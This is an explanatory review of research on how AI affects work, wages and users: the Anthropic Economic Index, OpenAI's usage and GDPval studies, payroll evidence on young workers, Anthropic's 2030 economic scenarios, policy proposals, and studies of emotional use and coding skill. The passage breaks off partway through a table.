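Businesses delegate much more. In the August data, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation. This is unsurprising, because the API lets a company's software send a request and use the answer with no person involved. By November, office and administrative work, including sorting email, processing documents and scheduling, had grown to 13% of API use. Over the next three months, the shares of automated trading and of sales outreach, such as researching customers and drafting cold emails, each at least doubled.

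### New behaviour or a new method

Several changes in the Index partly reflect how Anthropic collects the data. For example, the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from about 36% in the first report to 49%. The later figure is cumulative and includes tasks that appeared in any earlier sample, so it can't fall and may rise even if use stays the same. Google's ATLAS study, which also counts the jobs that AI touches, found 68%, but such figures can't be compared unless they use the same minimum share of tasks.

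Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, caused a bigger problem because it breaks a programming job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the report on the February 2026 data, found a sharp fall in automation through the API. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, so it does not show that businesses had started keeping people more involved.

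Programmers' move to Claude Code also affects the figures for Claude.ai. When people who delegate whole programming jobs leave the chat service, a larger share of the remaining conversations is collaborative. The rise in augmentation from 52% to 53% is therefore weak evidence of a change in how people work.

Other changes have more ordinary causes. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Each earlier report sampled a single week, so an exam period or a tax deadline could distort its results. For its latest report, on spring 2026, Anthropic began sampling continuously. The new data showed that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

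The same report has better evidence that people delegate more when they use agents. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one human message in Claude Code. The report compares similar products at the same time, so changes in sampling can't explain the difference.

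### Skill, success and what is left of the job

The measures in *Economic primitives* are Claude's answers to questions about each conversation. They cover how complex the task is, how much skill the user and Claude show, how much Claude decides for itself, whether it succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal use. To measure complexity, for instance, Claude estimates how long a person would need to do the task without AI. To measure skill, it partly relies on an estimate of how many years of education someone would need to understand the messages.

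Anthropic found that Claude usually succeeded at tasks but did worse on those that would take a person longer. Adjusting for success rates makes estimates of exposure more realistic, since a job is less exposed if Claude often fails at its tasks. Data entry clerks and database architects still had high exposure after this adjustment.

Anthropic also asked what would be left of a job if the tasks that Claude does disappeared. Travel agents would lose planning complicated trips and keep more of the ticketing and payments, so their work would become less skilled. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations, so their work would become more skilled. The analysis only subtracts tasks from a list, so it doesn't show whether a company would still need as many property managers or pay them more.

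Success is probably the weakest measure, because Claude judges its own work. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing people with similar tasks reduced the gap to 3 points, and adding controls for country, model and purpose raised it to about 4. People may get better at using Claude with practice, but those who found it useless had probably left before six months, and Claude might also give higher ratings to conversations with clearer instructions.

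Most recently, Anthropic added a survey, linking answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their conversations so that it can compare what users expect with how they use Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. People who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job.

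This last result does not show that delegating is good for workers. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Someone who has built a successful business on Claude has good reason to delegate and to be cheerful about it. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 users, people in the quarter with the highest observed exposure mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the lowest.

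### OpenAI's evidence on use and ability

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* is the closest equivalent to the Index. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week and sending some 18 billion messages. The number of work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, but personal use grew faster, so the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%.

Chatterji and his co-authors counted 49% of messages as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. Among work messages, Doing made up 56%. Writing accounted for about 40% of work messages, and about two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text. They concluded that much of ChatGPT's value at work comes from helping people make decisions. They also reported that Asking messages got better answers, but that finding relies on the satisfaction classifier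 that performed poorly in their own checks.

Asking and Doing don't correspond to augmentation and automation. The baker's letter counts as Doing whether she sends ChatGPT's first draft or spends an hour revising it with ChatGPT.

With GDPval, published in September 2025, OpenAI tested what AI models can do instead of how people use them. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, using files that come with it. Experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in about 39%.

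Models have improved a lot since then. The 80% figure for office tasks in the headline of ECO's report on Chatterji's June 2026 talk appears to be a later result of the same kind.

GDPval is a better guide to ability than the 2023 ratings because experts judged finished work instead of guessing what a model could do. But each task came with clear instructions and the right files. A property manager spends much of the day finding out what the problem is, who has the documents and whether the owner will pay, so a model could win every comparison on letters and budgets and still be unable to do the job.

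### What has happened to jobs and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for effects on employment by comparing workers in the quarter of occupations with the highest observed exposure to workers in occupations with none. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. However, according to TechInformed, they found signs that hiring into exposed occupations had slowed for people aged 22 to 25. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a chart of job starts in which the two groups' labels were swapped.

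The fall in hiring was about 14% relative to the unexposed occupations, a result that Massenkoff and McCrory call barely statistically significant. Young people who didn't start a job in an exposed occupation may have stayed in the job they had or changed career, and survey records of who changed jobs also contain errors. Statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so unemployment figures for programmers don't include graduates who have never had a job.

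Brynjolfsson and colleagues used much more detailed data, from the payroll company ADP, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

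Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Most of the change among young workers came from firms hiring fewer of them, and the number who left increased little.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found no broad job losses and a weaker job market for young people in exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory used a survey with few young workers in each occupation to measure how many people start jobs, while the Stanford economists used payrolls to measure how many have jobs. If hiring stays 14% lower and people leave at the usual rate, the number employed will eventually be about 14% lower too. The payroll data also run to June 2026, three months after Anthropic's paper came out, and the gap was still widening.

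Neither study proves that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require. It is also larger in the ADP data, which include few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. AI seems likely to be part of the explanation, but 19% is not an estimate of the share of young people's jobs it has removed.

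The Stanford study is also not fully independent of the AI companies. Its employment data come from ADP, but it takes its main exposure scores from OpenAI's 2023 paper and its division between automation and augmentation from the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with exposure scores from other researchers, so the gap among young workers doesn't depend on OpenAI's ratings.

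### When one person does the work of three

Suppose three property managers each look after 200 flats, and then AI helps one of them look after all 600. She drafts every letter with Claude, corrects it and decides what to send. Her conversations would all count as augmentation, even though the firm no longer needs her two colleagues. The label describes how she works with Claude, but the number of jobs also depends on how much work there is.

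If each worker can produce three times as much and prices fall in proportion, then in a simple model:

jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = 3^(elasticity − 1)

Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. If it is 0.5, the number of jobs falls by about 42%. If it is 1, the number stays the same, and if it is 1.5, it grows by about 73%. Property managers might well be in the first group, because cheaper letters don't create more flats to manage. Software developers could be in the last if cheaper software leads companies to order much more of it.

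In its latest report, Anthropic found that conversations matched to better-paid occupations involved more work by Claude and more messages from the user, and it suggested that this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. That may be true for the person in the conversation, but the finding doesn't show how many colleagues the employer still needs.

Even so, the distinction seems to have some predictive value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment declines among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to augment their work. This is the best evidence that augmentation is better for workers, though the occupations compared differ in many other ways. People may use AI to augment their work in the same jobs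 where demand for human judgement was already growing.

How exposure is spread across a job may matter more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, an independent study of AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, found that firms wanted fewer workers in occupations with higher average exposure, but that the drop was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Workers can then spend their time on other tasks. A property manager who no longer writes letters can inspect more buildings, but someone who answers letters all day has no other work to switch to. Most of the study's data predate ChatGPT, so its estimates may not apply to language models, though the argument probably does.

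For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Only two companies had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation, while ten had hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce it and provide technical support. But about two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without it, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that six start-ups built around AI estimated they would employ, on average, four times as many people without it.

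These are managers' guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and every company was a customer. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out that the sample left out companies that had stopped using Claude. It also puts reduced hiring at only 11%, perhaps because it counted individual uses of AI instead of companies. So the interviews can't show how common these changes are in the economy, but they show how a company can employ fewer people without dismissing anyone.

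They also found that nine companies had cut contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer service staff. Qubit reports that one financial firm had dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad. If a company can describe work precisely enough to send it overseas, it can often give that work to AI too. US payroll studies miss these losses, which don't appear in ADP's records of American employees.

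Anthropic's own workforce is an extreme case. Code changes per engineer grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, but the value of the extra code is unknown. One person can also supervise only so much work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

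Anthropic was growing so fast that it still hired more technical staff than before, but the junior share of those hires fell from 27% to 9%. About a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Augmentation seems to have served Anthropic's experienced engineers well so far, but the company's staff records and Claude usage data don't include the junior engineers it would otherwise have hired.

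## Scenarios and policy proposals for an economy with advanced AI

Payroll records and usage data describe an economy where AI still does a small part of the work. To study one where it does much more, the companies' economists use models. They choose assumptions about what AI will be able to do, add rules for how firms and workers respond, and calculate the result. Nobody can check the result against real data for some years, so the best test for now is to change an assumption and see how much the result changes.

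### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to the start of 2030 and splits workers into two groups. The first, about 62% of US employment, does cognitive work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second includes everyone else, such as electricians and cleaners. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so in it AI can take over tasks only in the first group.

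The paper's split between cognitive workers and others is rough. Under its occupational codes, registered nurses are cognitive workers, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced coders might move into.

Five kinds of assumption separate the scenarios:

- **Capability** is the share of all work tasks that AI affects.
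- **Adoption** is how often people use AI for those tasks. If AI can write letters to tenants but property managers use it for four letters in ten, adoption is 40%.
- **Productivity** is how much more a worker or machine produces on a task with AI.
- **Replacement or support** is the share of AI's work that it does outright, together with the number of new tasks that appear for people.
- **Re-employment** depends mainly on how well an unemployed office worker can compete for jobs in the other group.

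| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group, compared with one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |

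All three scenarios start from the same estimates of capability and adoption in mid-2026. For capability, Korinek and colleagues used the observed exposure that Anthropic calculates from Claude conversations, which averages 14% across occupations. They set adoption at 10%, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. They based productivity on field trials, and their starting values are about a quarter of the gain Anthropic had earlier estimated from Claude conversations. The 2030 values are assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

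The first three assumptions determine how much more productive the economy becomes. In the substantial scenario the calculation is roughly:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income, and 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. Productivity therefore rises by about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3% because companies also build more data centres and buy more machines, which leaves the country's capital stock almost 14% larger than it would have been without AI.

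### Output and job losses

Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, an Axios article, gave the GDP level in each scenario. In January 2026 the levels were all between $30.98 trillion and $31.17 trillion. Taking $31.1 trillion as the starting point for the extreme scenario, average growth over the four years is:

(44.44 ÷ 31.1)^(1/4) − 1 = 9.3% a year

The second row of the table below comes from the same calculation. The other rows are from Brown and from Korinek and colleagues.

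| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in January 2030, trillions | $33.56 | $34.10 | $36.34 | $44.44 |
| Average yearly growth, 2026 to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Growth in the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
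| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme case, GDP growth averages 9.3%, less than five times the 2% that the model assumes without AI. Growth reaches 15.4% in the final year, or 7.7 times the 2% rate, which fits NPR's report that GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace. The scenarios barely differ before 2028 and then diverge quickly. If the economy grew at the final-year rate throughout, GDP would reach almost $58 trillion by 2030.

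NPR also reported that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in this scenario and that fewer than half of them find new ones. This roughly matches the table, where cognitive jobs fall by 21.5%, or about 13% of all jobs. Unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so about 5 in every 100 workers have moved to non-cognitive jobs.

In the extreme scenario, AI automates more than 40% of cognitive work, but the share of cognitive jobs that disappears is only about half as large, because the model spreads workers across all the remaining tasks, nearly half of which are still cognitive. For instance, a lawyer might spend more time with clients once AI does her research, while some of her colleagues leave the profession.

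Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. But only 3,259 people answered all five questions. Korinek and colleagues also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, including how many new tasks AI creates, which explains some of the agreement.

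### Who gets the gains

Whether the average worker gains or loses depends heavily on how quickly companies can add capital. When AI takes over office work, companies need more chips and data centres. If they can build these quickly, capital stays cheap and workers receive most of the gain as higher wages. If they can't, the owners of existing capital earn higher returns.

Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is then 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. It would be 9.2% lower if capital grew by only 1%, and 30.1% higher if capital were available without limit at an unchanged price. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this response for the coming years. The 3% figure is half of a published long-run estimate but more than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify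 it by pointing out that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can install the equipment within a year or two.

Even in the extreme scenario, the country could afford to compensate cognitive workers for their losses. The overall gain is almost three times what they lose, and a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore their income. Compensation could be harder with a weaker technology. When Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's disruption and a slow supply of capital, GDP rose by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain.

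Anthropic sent a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and its public guide lists unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. This may be the most serious objection, because the projected job losses depend almost entirely on two chosen numbers, the share of automation and the supply of new tasks. If AI in the substantial scenario created one new task for each one it automated, the eventual fall in cognitive jobs would be less than 0.5% under the paper's formula, instead of nearly 5%. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but fell to about half that rate over the next thirty years.

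Other reviewers thought Anthropic may be underestimating how much AI could speed up research. In the model, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, and better ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues consider this effect a likely lower bound.

The model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which could put others out of work. Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a collapse in demand is unlikely, but in Anthropic's model it can't happen. The model also assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage in the new one. Real workers who lose a job and find another often take a pay cut of 10% to 20%, so the model probably understates the cost to individuals.

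### Why AI might change the size of firms

Anthropic's model includes tasks and workers but little detail on how firms organise them. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) focuses on this organisation. The essay is part of The Economics of Intelligence, a Google DeepMind project that studies why the economy has changed so little while AI agents have improved so much.

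They distinguish competence, meaning skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together. From the summary that Imas published and the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which appears to be the formal version, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Firms compete as organisations, so the skill of a single AI agent doesn't determine how much the economy changes.
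2. A bigger firm can divide work among specialists, but its members also have more trouble coordinating.
3. Beyond a certain size, the extra trouble outweighs the benefit of specialising, and output per worker falls. Competition therefore keeps firms near their best size.
4. Greater competence raises output at every size and leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination makes a larger firm worthwhile.
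5. AI agents can be copied and may not have the same trouble coordinating as people.
6. If their coordination passes a certain threshold, firms can therefore grow far beyond today's limits, and the structure of the economy changes with them.

Imas calls the current limit the "Coasian ceiling", after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm grows until doing one more task in-house costs as much as paying someone else to do it.

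*Organizing Intelligence* gives an example with twelve coders. Two firms of six produce 59.5 units in total, or about 5.0 per coder, while one firm of twelve produces 57.2, or about 4.8 per coder. The difference is only about 4%, but under strong competition it is enough to favor two firms.

If AI doubled each coder's competence, and this doubled output at every firm size, the six-person firms would produce about 9.9 per coder and the twelve-person firm 9.5. Six would still be the best size. The twelve-person firm would become worthwhile only if coordination improved.

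The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is probably too simple. A coder who makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, so greater competence can also make coordination easier. Still, the essay describes a real bottleneck, because people have limited time to check what their agents produce, even if the agents get better at writing.

The project calls AI that passes the competence threshold "supercompetent" and AI that passes the coordination threshold "supercooperative". Artificial superintelligence is both. Most benchmarks test a single agent on a task, so they could fail to show when AI passes the coordination threshold.

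### Why wages might change first

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. One possible reason is that an employer can use AI in bargaining before using it to replace anyone. Suppose a coder contributes 5 units of output and earns 4.5, and AI agents become able to do her job for 4. Her employer can now refuse to pay more than 4, and she may accept if other firms offer less. Her pay falls, but the firm keeps the same number of coders. Employment changes only when she leaves, which happens if the cost of the agents then falls below what she could earn elsewhere. If AI makes her more valuable instead, her pay could rise before the firm hires anyone.

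This order depends on wages adjusting quickly. Korinek and colleagues review research showing that employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it. Pay for new hires is much more flexible. In their extreme scenario, if wages can adjust immediately, wages for cognitive work fall by 42% and unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8% above their level without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24%.

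The evidence so far gives little support to the wages-first prediction. Payroll data already show fewer young people in exposed jobs, while studies of starting pay in those jobs have had mixed results. Imas and his co-authors may still be right about a later stage, when AI can do more of an experienced worker's job.

### Paying people whose work disappears

If most of the gains go to the owners of capital, faster growth alone won't help someone who has lost a job. Anthropic argues in a separate document that the main challenge is to share the gains, and its co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that "policymakers should get ready to spend". Google DeepMind's economists have done more to compare ways of sharing the gains.

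The essay *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. The research paper of the same name assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies. Its scenarios range from temporary disruption to an economy that needs almost no human labour. The essay probably covers fewer policies because it is written for general readers. It is unclear whether its eleven policies are the best of the twenty-four or whether some combine several of them. This matters because a policy that looks average among eleven strong candidates might look good on the longer list.

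The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy, which means choosing policies that will not look like a serious mistake in any scenario. A simple version, with invented scores out of 10, shows how such a choice can work:

| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | Almost no human labour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
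| Universal basic income | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same column. Retraining is the best choice if disruption is mild, but its regret is 8 if human labour is hardly needed. The negative income tax ranks first because its regret is never more than 2. Changing a single score can change this ranking, since universal basic income would rank first if it scored 7 under mild disruption, which would make its largest regret 1.

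So the scores need to be reliable, and the paper produces them with an automated multi-agent evaluation. Software agents can assess twenty-four policies in many scenarios far more quickly than a panel of economists. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If n agents have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

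Ten agents with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents, so their agreement would add very little to the opinion of one agent. Comparing their scores with those of human experts would be a better check.

### How a negative income tax would work

Under a negative income tax, people with low earnings receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned:

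payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

A property manager who loses her job and finds no other work receives $12,000. If she earns $10,000 from part-time work, the payment falls to $7,000 and she has $17,000 in total. The payment stops once her earnings reach $24,000.

This policy is appealing under uncertainty because spending adjusts automatically. Government payments stay low if AI displaces few people and rise without a new law if it displaces many. Harvard economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who studied how different AI scenarios could affect US federal debt, also conclude that policies able to cope with several scenarios would be especially valuable.

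But the tax would provide a minimum income and would not compensate people for most of what they lose. An accountant whose pay fell from $100,000 to $88,500, in line with cognitive wages in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would receive nothing. If nobody earned wages, everybody would receive the full $12,000, and the policy would become a universal basic income.

The recommendation also assumes that the government can still raise the money. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that advanced AI could gradually erode both main sources of tax revenue, labour income and human consumption. They suggest that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces human labour, but expect these to come under pressure later too. Korinek now works for Anthropic, a competitor of Google, but the problem they describe is a general one in public finance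 and doesn't depend on which company is right about AI.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. A government that relied on taxing wages would have hardly any extra revenue to support far more people. It would need to tax capital or consumption, or help people to own capital themselves. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho examine how proposals for universal redistribution differ once the government has raised the money. They point out that people who enter the transition with few savings could have nothing to live on afterwards. A regular payment would support them, but they would depend on the government continuing to make it.

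### Training people to use AI

OpenAI's proposals are more optimistic about jobs. *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) recommends that all employees have access to a capable AI assistant and paid time to learn how to use it. It also recommends that employers design training with unions and that customers can easily switch between AI providers. Employers would also support building AI infrastructure in their communities, and government agencies would make public data available for training AI and use AI to simplify their own rules.

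The document also promotes two OpenAI services, a certification scheme for AI skills and a platform that matches employers with people who have those skills. OpenAI promises to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. The company issued the proposals in its own name and filed them under Global Affairs, so policy staff probably wrote them, though the economists may have contributed. OpenAI's 2026 *Intelligence Age* essays, by contrast, present their authors' own views.

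OpenAI's central assumption is that companies usually do more of a task when AI makes it cheaper, so the total amount of work can grow. In the model of the three property managers, this means an elasticity above 1. OpenAI adds that new jobs will follow only if companies use AI to help people rather than replace them, but it leaves that choice largely to employers.

Its best evidence is a study of 5,179 customer support agents, who resolved about 14% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. The gain was about 34% for beginners. These productivity gains don't show what happened to the number of jobs. If customers had no more problems than before, the employer could handle them all with about 12% fewer agents.

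OpenAI also points to construction jobs. A five-gigawatt data-centre campus would create roughly 14,000 of them, lasting until the campus is finished, and about 4,000 permanent jobs once it is running. An investment of about $100 billion works out to $25 million per permanent job, not counting jobs at suppliers and in the surrounding area.

OpenAI puts the strongest contrary evidence in a footnote, where it acknowledges that Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues found a relative fall of about 13% in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. It calls this important early evidence and promises to return to the question as more data arrive. The Stanford team's 2026 estimate, which uses a longer run of payroll data, is 19%. The fall includes software developers, whom OpenAI presents in the same document as an example of AI helping people do more.

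OpenAI's plan may also fall short in Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios, where many displaced office workers need to move into occupations that AI barely affects. A certificate in using AI may help someone do an office job better or compete for one that remains, but someone who wants to become an electrician needs an apprenticeship and an income while completing it.

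## Effects on users' feelings, skills and control over AI agents

AI can also affect people whose jobs are safe. They might confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, learn less because AI does the hard part of their work, or stop checking what an AI agent does on their computer. Researchers can learn little about these effects from usage data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that datasets of real use usually contain millions of observations but don't measure what anyone learned, while experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. Research on feelings has the same difficulty, so OpenAI tried both methods at once.

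### Emotional use of ChatGPT and Claude

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines an analysis of real conversations with a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. For the analysis, the researchers applied 25 classifiers to more than three million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Five classifiers check for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one of them detects its theme, narrower classifiers check for details, such as whether the user asks for support or the model calls the user "honey".

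The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users showed more signs of emotional use on every classifier, but most of them still showed a given sign rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. An average for all ChatGPT users would therefore provide very little information about the people most at risk.

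Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time. Most showed no change or fewer signs, and a small group showed more. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase, because a divorce or bereavement could have produced the same pattern in the data.

A randomised trial can separate these explanations. The researchers gave ChatGPT accounts to 2,539 people and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or free choice). Of the recruits, 981 completed the study, about 109 in each of the nine groups. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

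The engaging voice is assigned at random, so lonely people are about as likely to land in one group as in another. If the group with the engaging voice ends up lonelier, the voice is the likely cause. Usage data can't show this, because people choose how they use ChatGPT. On the ordinary service, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, but in the trial, ChatGPT's own messages showed such signs more often in text than in either voice. Much of the difference on the ordinary service probably came from who chose to use voice, and why.

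Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned version or topic on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. This result got a lot of weight in both papers, but it is only a correlation, because the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. People may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were already lonely.

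Phang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis that linked both voices to less loneliness and dependence than text, but only after it adjusted for time spent. That adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. If an engaging voice keeps ordinary people talking for 20 minutes a day, but only the loneliest people use text for that long, comparing everyone who spent 20 minutes will make the voice look better than it is.

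The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. Each version had about 327 users, so in a simple comparison of two versions:

smallest difference the trial would detect 80% of the time ≈ 2.8 × √(1/327 + 1/327) = 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's starting scores would make the ChatGPT trial somewhat more sensitive, but it could still miss modest effects, and four weeks is a short time to become dependent on anything. Participants ended the month less lonely on average and also socialising less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes. More than 60% of the recruits didn't complete the study, and those who did may have liked ChatGPT more than those who dropped out.

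Anthropic's 2025 study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, relied on usage data alone. Of roughly 4.5 million conversations, about 131,000 (2.9%) were emotional, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of the total. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, mostly for safety reasons, and users' language became slightly more positive as the conversations went on. The data don't show whether users felt better the next day, or whether a friend who disagreed with them more often would have helped more.

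OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* found that a similarly low share of messages, 1.9%, were about relationships and personal reflection. But at ChatGPT's July 2025 traffic, that was about 340 million messages a week.

### Learning to code with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured learning directly in 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone got up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Then, without AI, they took a 27-point quiz with 14 questions on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

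In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then 25% of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

In the main study, the group with AI scored about 50% on average and the group without it about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points, or 15% of the marks available, although Anthropic gives it as 17%. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The size of the gap in scores is also uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

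The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors was useful practice. If so, using AI may weaken the skill people need to check the code it writes.

The researchers also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

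| How they used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
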